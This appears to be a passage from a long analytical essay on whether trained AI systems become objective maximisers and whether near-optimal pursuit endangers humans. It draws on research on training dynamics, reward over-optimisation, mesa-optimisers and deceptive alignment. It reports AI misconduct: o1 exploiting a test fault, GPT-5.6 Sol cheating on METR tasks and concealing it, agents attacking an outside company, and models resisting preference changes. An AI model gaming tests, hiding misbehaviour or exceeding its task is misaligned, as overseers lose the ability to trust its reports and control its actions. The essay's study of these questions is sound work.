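The slow drift is often predictable even though the individual steps are erratic. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2025) give an equation for the smoothed path of the weights and find that it predicts long runs accurately. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) extend the theory to AdamW, which developers commonly use to train language models. Part of their analysis uses a formula whose stationary points include both settings where gradient descent stops and pairs of settings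 that it alternates between, such as *w* = 1 and *w* = 5.

None of this rules out the weights settling if training went on long enough. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the loss oscillates and then converges, at a point whose sharpness is just under the threshold. In the two-parameter network, the sharpness on the valley floor is 4(*u*² + *v*²), which is 25 at *u* = 2 and *v* = 1.5 but 40 at *u* = 1 and *v* = 3. With a step size of 0.06 the threshold is about 33, so gradient descent can settle at the first point but not at the second. Both points have zero loss, so the step size affects which zero-loss solutions training can find.

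### Why developers stop training a language model

Developers of large language models normally decide in advance how much text and computing to use, and plan for the step size to fall towards the end of the run, rather than training until the weights reach a minimum. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a recent example, the openly documented OLMo-2 family of models. The main training stage of OLMo-2 reportedly used 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and over 90% of the total computing.

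Training to a minimum would usually be a poor use of a computing budget. In 2022, DeepMind compared two language models it had trained with about the same amount of computing. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and did better on most tests. A developer with a fixed budget therefore does best to balance the size of the model against the amount of text. Many developers now train small models for much longer than this balance suggests, because small models take less computing to run. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters trained on about 570, and even then the length of training was set by the budget.

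Measuring the curvature of a large model's loss used to take too much computing, so Kalra and colleagues tested how large a step in the current direction would make the loss rise. They doubled or halved a trial step and then narrowed the range, which took five or six evaluations of the loss. They used this test to show that sharpness kept rising during the training of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

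Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, give more direct evidence that language models don't stop at a minimum. In every training run they examined, with models of up to 787 million parameters, the loss curved downwards in some directions throughout, which can't happen at a local minimum. The downward curvature was weak, less than a tenth as strong as the sharpest upward curvature at most of the points they checked. They also found that edge-of-stability behaviour was common but disappeared when the step size or the batches became small enough.

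The gradient may even grow late in training. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) describes a 120-million-parameter language model whose gradient grew during the second half of a 200-billion-token run. Changing the training method removed most of the increase and lowered the loss, so the original method caused at least part of it. A 10-billion-token run, a length researchers often use to compare methods, was too short to show the increase.

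The weights slow down when the step size falls at the end of a run, but this doesn't show that they have found a minimum, because with a step size of zero they would stop anywhere. Kalra and colleagues found that sharpness rises again as the step size falls, much as it did when Cohen, Kaur and colleagues reduced the step size in their experiments.

### What reinforcement learning changes

After this first stage, called pre-training, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers or completed tasks. This replaces the training objective, so weights that were close to a minimum of the old loss may be far from the best score on the new one. The training data also stops being fixed, because the model learns from its own attempts and every update changes the next batch.

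Progress can stall even when much better behaviour is possible. In one common method, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem that it solves once in a thousand tries. All eight will fail 99.2% of the time, and because they then get the same score, the model learns nothing from the problem. If it solves the problem half the time, there is a 99.2% chance that the eight attempts include both successes and failures, so it can usually learn from them. The model's score can level off because the remaining problems are too hard for it to learn from, and it may start to improve again if the developers supply easier versions.

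Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model. The optimum of the combined score then balances reward against closeness to the old behaviour, so even perfect training wouldn't produce the model that earns the most reward.

### When the task keeps changing

All this assumes that the task stays the same. If the correct answer in the one-parameter example changed from 6 to 10, the best *w* would move from 3 to 5, and gradient descent would have to follow it. A system that keeps learning for as long as it is in use faces such changes all the time.

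Large networks can gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture. In an earlier version of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers, even though the later tasks were no harder. Over time, many units stopped responding to any input, and the weights grew large, which slowed further learning.

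Dohare and colleagues prevented most of this loss by continually resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values. Keeping the weights small also helped. But the resets deliberately disturb the network instead of letting it settle.

Most of today's language models don't have this problem because developers stop changing the weights before release. An AI that kept learning for years might never get close to the optimum of any one training objective, because the objective would change first.

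### Learners that adapt to each other

The target also moves when several systems learn from one another. In matching pennies, players A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins a point from B if the choices match, and B wins a point from A if they differ. A player's *lean* is 1 for always choosing heads, −1 for always tails and 0 for choosing each half the time. If A's lean is *x* and B's is *y*, A's average score is *xy* and B's is −*xy*.

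The slope of A's score is *y*, and the slope of B's score is −*x*. Suppose both players adjust their leans at the same time by half of their own slope, without going past 1 or −1, and A starts with a slight preference for heads:

| Round | A's lean | B's lean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.38 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.75 |
| 7 | −1 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 1 | −0.11 |
| 21 | −1 | 0.11 |

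B moves towards tails to avoid matching A. A then moves towards tails to match B, which gives B a reason to go back to heads. From round 7 onwards they repeat the same loop every 14 rounds. If both had a lean of zero, neither could gain by changing, but they never get there. With smaller adjustments, the leans still spiral slowly outwards until they reach the limits.

Over a full loop, each player's lean averages zero and A's score averages within about a thousandth of a point of zero. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that the players had settled, just as a flat loss curve can make it look as if a network's weights have settled.

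With more choices, play can become chaotic. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) showed this for two simple learners playing rock-paper-scissors. Other learning rules do settle, including some that take into account the opponent's likely next move. Developers can also break up cycles by training a system against its old versions as well as its latest one, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II.

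A single AI with no serious rivals might have a fixed best plan. If many AIs and people keep adapting to one another, each one's best plan depends on what the others are doing, and the group may never settle into stable behavior. Bystanders still wouldn't be safe, since an arms race can do a lot of damage without ever reaching an equilibrium.

### Missing the training optimum and planning well

Even if gradient descent never finds the global optimum, an AI may still push its goals to extremes, because a network with imperfect weights can be part of a system that plans very well. In 2017, DeepMind reported that its Go program AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves before playing. When the same network, with the same weights, chose moves without any search, its rating was 3,055. A player that far behind would be expected to win about one game in 200,000.

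A perfectly trained system doesn't have to be a maximiser. Suppose developers train a network to predict the moves of weak chess players. At the global optimum of that objective, the network gives each blunder exactly the probability that a weak player would make it. Its outputs aren't chosen to win the game or to change anything outside it.

A task can be so demanding that only a system that plans could score well on it. A high score would then be good evidence of planning because the task requires it, and a system could achieve that score while its weights were still changing.

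## Whether trained systems push an objective to the limit

A system can plan very well without being a maximiser in the sense of premise 1. A courier may work out the shortest route through a town, deliver every parcel and go home. A maximising courier might have a goal that no round of deliveries could complete, such as making the post as reliable as possible for all time, and would always put it before everything else. Researchers disagree about whether training produces AI systems that are maximisers.

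### What reward does to a system

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not end up wanting reward, because reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish rather than thoughts about the button, so it has no particular reason to seize the button.

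One reply is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that pursue reward. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for spreading their genes but didn't produce animals with that goal. Selection also can't separate reward from whatever always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a target that is the only red object in the room, training favours going to red things as strongly as it favours pursuing reward.

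Certain reinforcement learning methods are proven to find the behaviour with the highest reward. One such method, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly updates every entry from its neighbours. Suppose a drug ten steps away is worth 100, and each step of distance takes off 10%. The drug is then worth about 35 where the agent stands, so if staying put is worth 20, the agent goes to get it. Turner thinks these proofs have no bearing on real systems, because an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A system that never tampers with its reward during training may never learn to make tampering a goal.

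Turner expects trained systems to care somewhat about reward, as many people care about pleasure, and accepts that the training method might matter. Practice at mazes mainly strengthens maze-solving and practice at sonnets mainly strengthens sonnet-writing, but a habit of looking for whatever earns reward would help with both. Training on many tasks might therefore strengthen that habit more than any single skill, and developers train today's language models on a wide range of tasks. Even a method that only adjusts behaviour can produce a network that makes plans, and it might plan how to get reward. Reward need not become a system's goal, but Turner's argument doesn't establish how often it will.

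Premise 1 could be true even if Turner is right, because a robot that cared only about tidiness could push tidiness to the limit. By Turner's reasoning, it would also protect that goal by not pressing the button, because a robot that came to care about the button would stop putting rubbish away. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, adds that the AI would probably want to control the button so that nobody could change its values against its wishes.

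### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training could produce a *learned optimiser*, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. This is a trained network that itself searches for options that score well on some internal objective of its own. Training would have built that search into the network's weights, whereas DeepMind's programmers wrote AlphaGo Zero's search procedure by hand.

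Training might produce a system that pushes an objective to the limit, because a general method can take less space to store than a list of answers. A network that memorised the way through a thousand mazes with 50 turns each would need to store 50,000 turns, whereas a short search procedure could solve all of them and new ones too.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that such networks may optimise when nobody intended them to, or may optimise for the wrong thing. They are especially concerned about *deceptive alignment*, which is close to scheming. A deceptively aligned network pursues the training objective only as a means to its own goal.

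A learned optimiser can have a limited goal, just as a car's navigation software searches for the fastest route to an address and its objective covers nothing beyond the journey. Learned optimisation could explain how a network comes to pick the highest-scoring option, but premise 1 also depends on how much of the world the score covers and whether the goal is ever completed.

### Minds with many aims

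Turner and Pope later developed an alternative called shard theory, which describes a trained mind as a collection of wants, each formed in certain situations and active again in similar ones. A person may care about dogs when a dog is nearby and about winning when a chessboard is on the table, without having one objective that ranks every possible world.

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post about a study of AI errors, thinks it is contrived to see people as getting better and better at pursuing one goal. People have projects and get better at them, but the projects don't have to contribute to a larger one, and a new interest doesn't have to fit with the old ones. If advanced AI systems are like this, the question of what lies at the optimum of their objective may have no stable answer.

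The same commenter is nevertheless more than 80% confident that building human-level AI soon would leave no human future. The commenter compares humanity to an ant colony next to a more capable creature, arguing that if the creature has any opinions about how things should be, the ants' opinions won't matter for long. This argument doesn't require the AI to be a maximiser, but it also no longer relies on the global optimum of the AI's objective. The ants' fate depends on which of the creature's wants prevail. People are not maximisers, and they have exterminated some species and protected others.

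### Do incoherent agents lose?

Omohundro's argument about a driver who wastes fuel by circling between three cities is a *coherence argument*. The theorems behind such arguments show that if an agent can compare every pair of outcomes, and its preferences never run in a circle, it chooses as if it gave each outcome a score and picked the highest. If its preferences between gambles meet further conditions, it maximises the expected score.

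However, the score can be about anything. A robot that spins on the spot forever perfectly maximises time spent spinning. If the driver enjoys driving between the three cities, the fuel isn't wasted. Coherence leads towards seizing resources only if more resources would help achieve the objective, and the theorems don't imply that they would.

An agent might also avoid losses without being able to compare every pair of outcomes. Suppose someone can't decide between a job in music and a job in law, and a small rise in the music salary doesn't settle it. They might swap the better-paid music job for the law job, and then the law job for the worse-paid music job, which leaves them worse off. To prevent this, they only need to refuse anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then keep the law job. No single score describes these preferences, because the law job would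 have to score the same as both music jobs, and the better-paid music job has to score higher than the other.

The self-repair that Omohundro expects therefore pushes an AI to pursue more efficiently whatever it already cares about, and this pressure may stop well before one objective controls everything.

### Yudkowsky's case for systems that go hard

Yudkowsky makes a more practical argument in MIRI's article on sunlight. He claims that training an AI on harder and harder problems teaches it to "go hard" on them. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a test of its hacking skills, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model looked for another way, found a second fault, and used it to get the answer without completing the challenge as intended.

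OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. This taught it to notice its errors, go back and try a different approach. Yudkowsky regards these behaviors as parts of going hard. He compares o1 to the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn without any human-like passion. Someone could build a version that gives up a pawn or two once its win is certain, but that would take extra work.

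He also thinks companies would replace an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. An AI that gives up easily can't cure cancer and earns less money, and if OpenAI stopped there, a competitor would continue.

This is good evidence that developers will build persistent systems. But Stockfish's persistence is confined to the chessboard, so Yudkowsky needs a further argument that an AI would go beyond winning at a task and enclose the Sun. He argues that an objective covering everything in an AI's picture of the world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. If training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, he expects that at least one of them will always benefit from a bit more energy.

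If each of a hundred goals independently had a 5% chance of being unlimited in this way, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one was, which seems to support Soares. In practice the chances would not be independent, because the goals would all come from the same training, and an unlimited goal would also need enough influence over the AI's actions to matter. More importantly, the same calculation applies to goals that favour people. If each goal had a 5% chance of including some concern for living humans, there would also be a 99.4% chance that at least one did, and a weight slightly above a billionth might be enough to keep people alive. Anyone who expects at least one of so many goals to be unlimited has to explain why none would include such concern. Soares would answer that the AI is likely to care about something that only resembles humans.

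### Preferences fitted to language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B" for the outcome they preferred. To reduce the effect of the order in which the options appeared, they asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

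They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. In their model, the score of each outcome *x* follows a bell curve with a mean μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

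These scores fitted larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a circle like the driver's three cities, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Their scores for gambles were also closer to the average score of the possible results than smaller models' were. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest score more than 60% of the time.

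These results count against the view that language models just repeat unconnected opinions. They don't show that the models are maximisers, because a model can rank options consistently without wanting as much as possible of the one it ranks highest. A maximiser would also always pick its favourite, whereas the model did so 60% of the time, and it was only answering questions.

The most widely discussed result is about human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores for saving *N* people from a given country,

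*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

and used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny having such preferences if someone asks it directly.

The method can turn a small difference in *b* into a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same *a* but their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate is *e* to the power of *d*/*a*. A rate of ten to one therefore requires a difference of 2.3 when *a* is 1, but only 0.23 when *a* is 0.1. The wording may also affect the results. The question describes the options as observations and asks which "implied state of the world" the model prefers, so an answer could reflect what else the observation suggests.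 For example, news that doctors saved ten people in some country might imply that a disaster had happened there. The models also had no option to answer that the lives are equally valuable. If a model has no preference and always answers "A", combining its answers from both orders of the options makes it look indifferent, which is reasonable, but any slight bias that remains affects the estimated exchange rate.

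The most important finding for human survival is that the models treated lives as having some value, even though they compared them unfairly. On a logarithmic curve, going from one survivor to ten adds as much value as going from a billion to ten billion. A maximiser with this objective would try hard to keep a few people alive but give much less weight to how many. It would be rash to expect any actual AI to follow the curve that far, but the measurements don't support the idea that today's models are exactly indifferent to people.

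Other measurements were mixed. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, though some capable models were exceptions. But larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed in the future. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

### Systematic and erratic failures

If an AI fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea to study the errors of language models. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into *bias*, how far its typical answer is from the correct one, and *variance*, how much its answers differ from one another. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

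For example, suppose the correct answer is 10, errors are squared, and a model gives each of two answers half the time:

| Answers | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 7 and 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Because harder questions take more reasoning, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. More of the error came from variance in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, although about as many were correct.

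Even so, long reasoning may not be the cause. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support, but several that a long argument can support. Anyone who answered such a question repeatedly would give more varied answers after thinking longer.

The results for larger models were less clear. As Qwen3 models increased in size to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they became more erratic or stayed about the same. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simple optimiser stepping towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right direction sooner than they learned to follow it consistently. This is one of the more direct tests of whether a network can become an optimiser, though the problem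 was very simple.

In a February 2026 blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues wrote that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence differs greatly from the usual meaning of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has almost the maximum error-incoherence but makes so few errors that it could be very good at pursuing a goal, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has no error-incoherence. The post adds that for Gemma 3, another model family in the study, errors became more systematic as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing term and that they had overstated some of the implications,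 especially for superintelligence.

Hägele and colleagues qualify their findings. Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they believe the models' training objectives matched those answers well. They worry that if developers trained a model on a badly chosen objective, the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted would cause most of the model's errors as it became more capable. The danger in the argument from the optimum is a systematic error of this kind.

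An erratic system could still overpower people. According to *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 1,000 that uses 5% of it coherently would then be more effective than one with a capability of 40 that uses 90%. Google, for example, is probably less well coordinated now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more.

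### Keeping a quantity in balance

Another way to test premise 1 is to give a model a goal that is best met by a certain amount of something and see whether it stops at that amount. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) did this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly fluctuating quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. Both models mostly succeeded.

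The language models often failed when they had to keep two quantities close to their targets. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near the target of 100 for about 40 steps, then began adding to one when it should have waited for it to fall. By the end, that quantity was 227 above its target. In another run, the model added more and more at almost every step, until the excess was nearly 11,000.

A third task rewarded the model for collecting two resources, with diminishing returns for each. Claude 3.5 Haiku started by collecting both, but in one run it switched entirely to one and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. If each total contributed its natural logarithm to the score, the score would be about 12.0, compared with 12.8 for an equal split. Telling the models explicitly to balance the two resources helped, but some runs still failed.

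Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models can come to resemble runaway optimisers. The models do resemble them, but in these tasks they lost reward by running away, so they were not maximising the score they had been told about. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a language model picks up the pattern of its own recent actions and continues it. A model that has just added 25, 30 and 35 may add 40 next, just as it would continue any other list. They also suggest that models may fall back on a general assumption that more is better, and the results can't separate these explanations. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose to illustrate the types of failure and gave no overall failure rates, so their results are a poor guide to how common such failures are.

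A process that keeps going for no reason can still be dangerous if it controls something important. But it doesn't look for the best way to achieve anything, so there is less reason to expect it to anticipate people's attempts to stop it.

### Cheating in tests

Evidence of persistence is stronger in more recent models. In June, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR normally estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

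GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. It exploited faults in the tests or used strategies that the tasks ruled out, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
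| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In a post that OpenAI had the right to review, it also reported that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour.

Cheating of this kind shows that the model will look for unintended ways to pass a test, but it doesn't show what the model's goal was. A system whose goal was reward, one whose goal was to finish the task and one that had merely learned that shortcuts often work could all behave in the same way. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, which fits better with a collection of habits than with one goal that the model pursues everywhere.

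In August, METR published an investigation of a more serious case, in which AI agents attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how a scorer worked. Their actions went well beyond the test, but their purpose still seemed connected to it.

### From finishing a task to controlling the future

An agent can do serious harm outside its task even if none of its goals outlast the task. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it passes a test by five o'clock and 0 if it doesn't, and it has a 90% chance of passing. If taking over someone else's computer would raise that to 95%, an agent that cares only about its score will take it over. After five o'clock, it has no more use for the computer. An agent that wanted to pass as many tests as possible for all time would want to keep the computer, acquire others and prevent people from switching it off. Before five o'clock, the two agents might behave identically.

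To tell them apart, researchers would need to see whether an agent gives up some of its score on the present task in exchange for later influence, or keeps gathering resources when there is nothing left to do. A small experiment by Mazeika and colleagues comes closest. They had models choose between $1,000 immediately and various sums up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, which gives more weight to the distant future than a constant discount rate does. If a one-month delay lowers the value of money by 9%, a dollar in five years is worth 14 cents now on a hyperbolic curve, but about a third of a cent at a constant rate. But the choices were hypothetical, a language model has little use for money, and GPT-4o didn't have to give up anything to answer.

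Yudkowsky would not find the lack of evidence for long-term ambitions reassuring. He points out that nobody has ever offered an easygoing person the universe, so their modest life doesn't show that they would turn it down. The same is true of AI systems that have never had a realistic chance of gaining lasting power. This weakens the evidence against premise 1 but provides no evidence for it.

Better behaviour in later models might not settle the question either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think ordinary pre-release tests could rule this out, because that would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

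## How far short of the optimum humans are already at risk

Premise 3 requires an AI to get close enough to its best feasible outcome that humans do not survive. *Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema* concedes that the danger needn't lie near the global maximum. It arises wherever a strategy the AI could carry out leads to an outcome that scores well on its objective but is bad for people.

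An AI's score can be only loosely connected to human survival. Suppose the score is the share of the Sun's light that the AI uses. Earth receives less than a billionth of that light, so an AI that covered only Earth with solar panels would kill everyone while achieving less than a billionth of the best possible score. If it instead used all the light except Earth's, it would come within a billionth of the best score and leave everyone alive.

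*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. An AI maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI therefore loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An AI could do this while its score was still far below the highest possible.

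### Measuring over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means improving a proxy so far that the true objective gets worse. In the recommendation service with four attributes, for example, people were best off when the proxy was at 71% of its maximum. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models.

Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as a proxy for those preferences. Collecting enough human judgements to study this would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and used those as proxies.

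The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from those of the original model with a distance *d*, where

*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The quantity on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They found that the true reward closely follows

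*d*(*a* − *b*·*d*),

where zero is the original model's average. The constant *a* sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and *b* sets how soon it turns down. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the formula gives:

| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 |
| 7 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2.1 |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

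With these illustrative constants, the true reward peaks at a distance of 5 and returns to zero at 10. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then confirmed it with up to 60,000, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.2. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), which returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

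Larger proxies and more training data led to higher true rewards. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true reward at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable model didn't over-optimise sooner. But neither model was planning how to exploit the proxy's flaws.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods can over-optimise too, and that the reinforcement learning curve fits their results well.

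In all these experiments, a true reward of zero means the answers are about as good as the original model's. The curves show that quality can fall long before the proxy reaches its maximum, but they can't show at what point an AI becomes deadly.

### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper represents each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. All possible ways of behaving then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it.

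Suppose a proxy rewards a robot for going north, but people want it to go 30° west of north. While the robot is in the middle of a room, every metre north takes it 0.87 metres in the direction people want. Then it meets a wall that runs 70° east of north. The robot can still get 0.34 metres further north for each metre it moves along the wall, so it continues, but each of those metres takes it 0.17 metres away from what people want.

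The robot's designers may know only that the true direction is within 30° of north. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the designers can avoid any loss by stopping the robot when its gain per metre falls below the sine of that angle, which is 0.5. The robot would then stop at the wall. This rule is the best one for the worst case, but it can forgo gains. If the true direction had been 30° east of north, each metre along the wall would have gained people 0.77 metres.

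They tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule also requires a reliable limit on the angle. If the true direction is further away than the designers think, the robot may do as much damage as it would without the rule.

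### When more optimisation does no harm

In the other 80.7% of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never fell from an earlier peak, so an imperfect proxy can be harmless even at its global optimum. This figure doesn't measure how often a developer's proxy would be safe, because the proxies in the experiments were mixtures of the true reward and an unrelated one.

Random error is one harmless kind of imperfection in a proxy. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise has three times the variance of the true reward. Gao and colleagues show that each point gained on the proxy then adds an average of a quarter of a point of true reward, so pushing the proxy further never makes people worse off. The true reward did fall in their experiments, so their proxies must have had some other kind of flaw.

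Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. If *K* is the KL divergence from the original model, the average gain in true reward is at most

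σ√(2 · min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *p* is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a particular question. In the most generous case, *p* is 1. A thousand comparisons then allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. Optimising beyond a divergence of about 7.6 in the first case, or 14.5 in the second, can't raise that limit.

Optimising a proxy harder needn't lower the true reward. Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that gives each answer its expected true reward given the data. The average true reward then equals the average proxy reward, so optimising harder can't reduce it. The true reward levels off once optimisation has used all the information in the data.

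In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*, as the model predicts, although for the smallest proxies ln *M* itself fitted about as well. However, these experiments tested ordinary answers to questions. A bell curve poorly describes a world in which one plan in a trillion kills everybody, and a proxy can do well on average while missing that plan.

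Measurements at low levels of optimisation may also miss the worst problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that different forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimisation becomes more powerful, from selecting for noise to deliberate manipulation of the measure.

### How much a safe objective has to specify

Marklund and colleagues prove a much more pessimistic result for an AI that maximises a fixed objective defined only on outcomes. They compare two baselines: acting at random, and a very capable AI that maximises an arbitrary objective. They expect random action to be useless but fairly safe, since a robot with an untrained network would fall over. They expect the capable AI to be catastrophic, because it would rearrange the world for no purpose people care about. This last expectation is close to premise 2, and they don't derive it from anything more basic.

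They then conclude that an objective must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about people's preferences for a capable AI to stay above some safety threshold. *D* measures the gap between the threshold and the result of maximising an arbitrary objective. *p* is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* is divided by *p* because the AI may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so the objective must also describe alternatives.

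Suppose the threshold is 0.5, maximising an arbitrary objective gives 0.001, and *p* is one in a billion. *D* is then about 4 bits, so the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A modern computer can easily handle that much data, though it would be a lot to write by hand. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they think specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes, and an AI might need millions or billions of alternatives.

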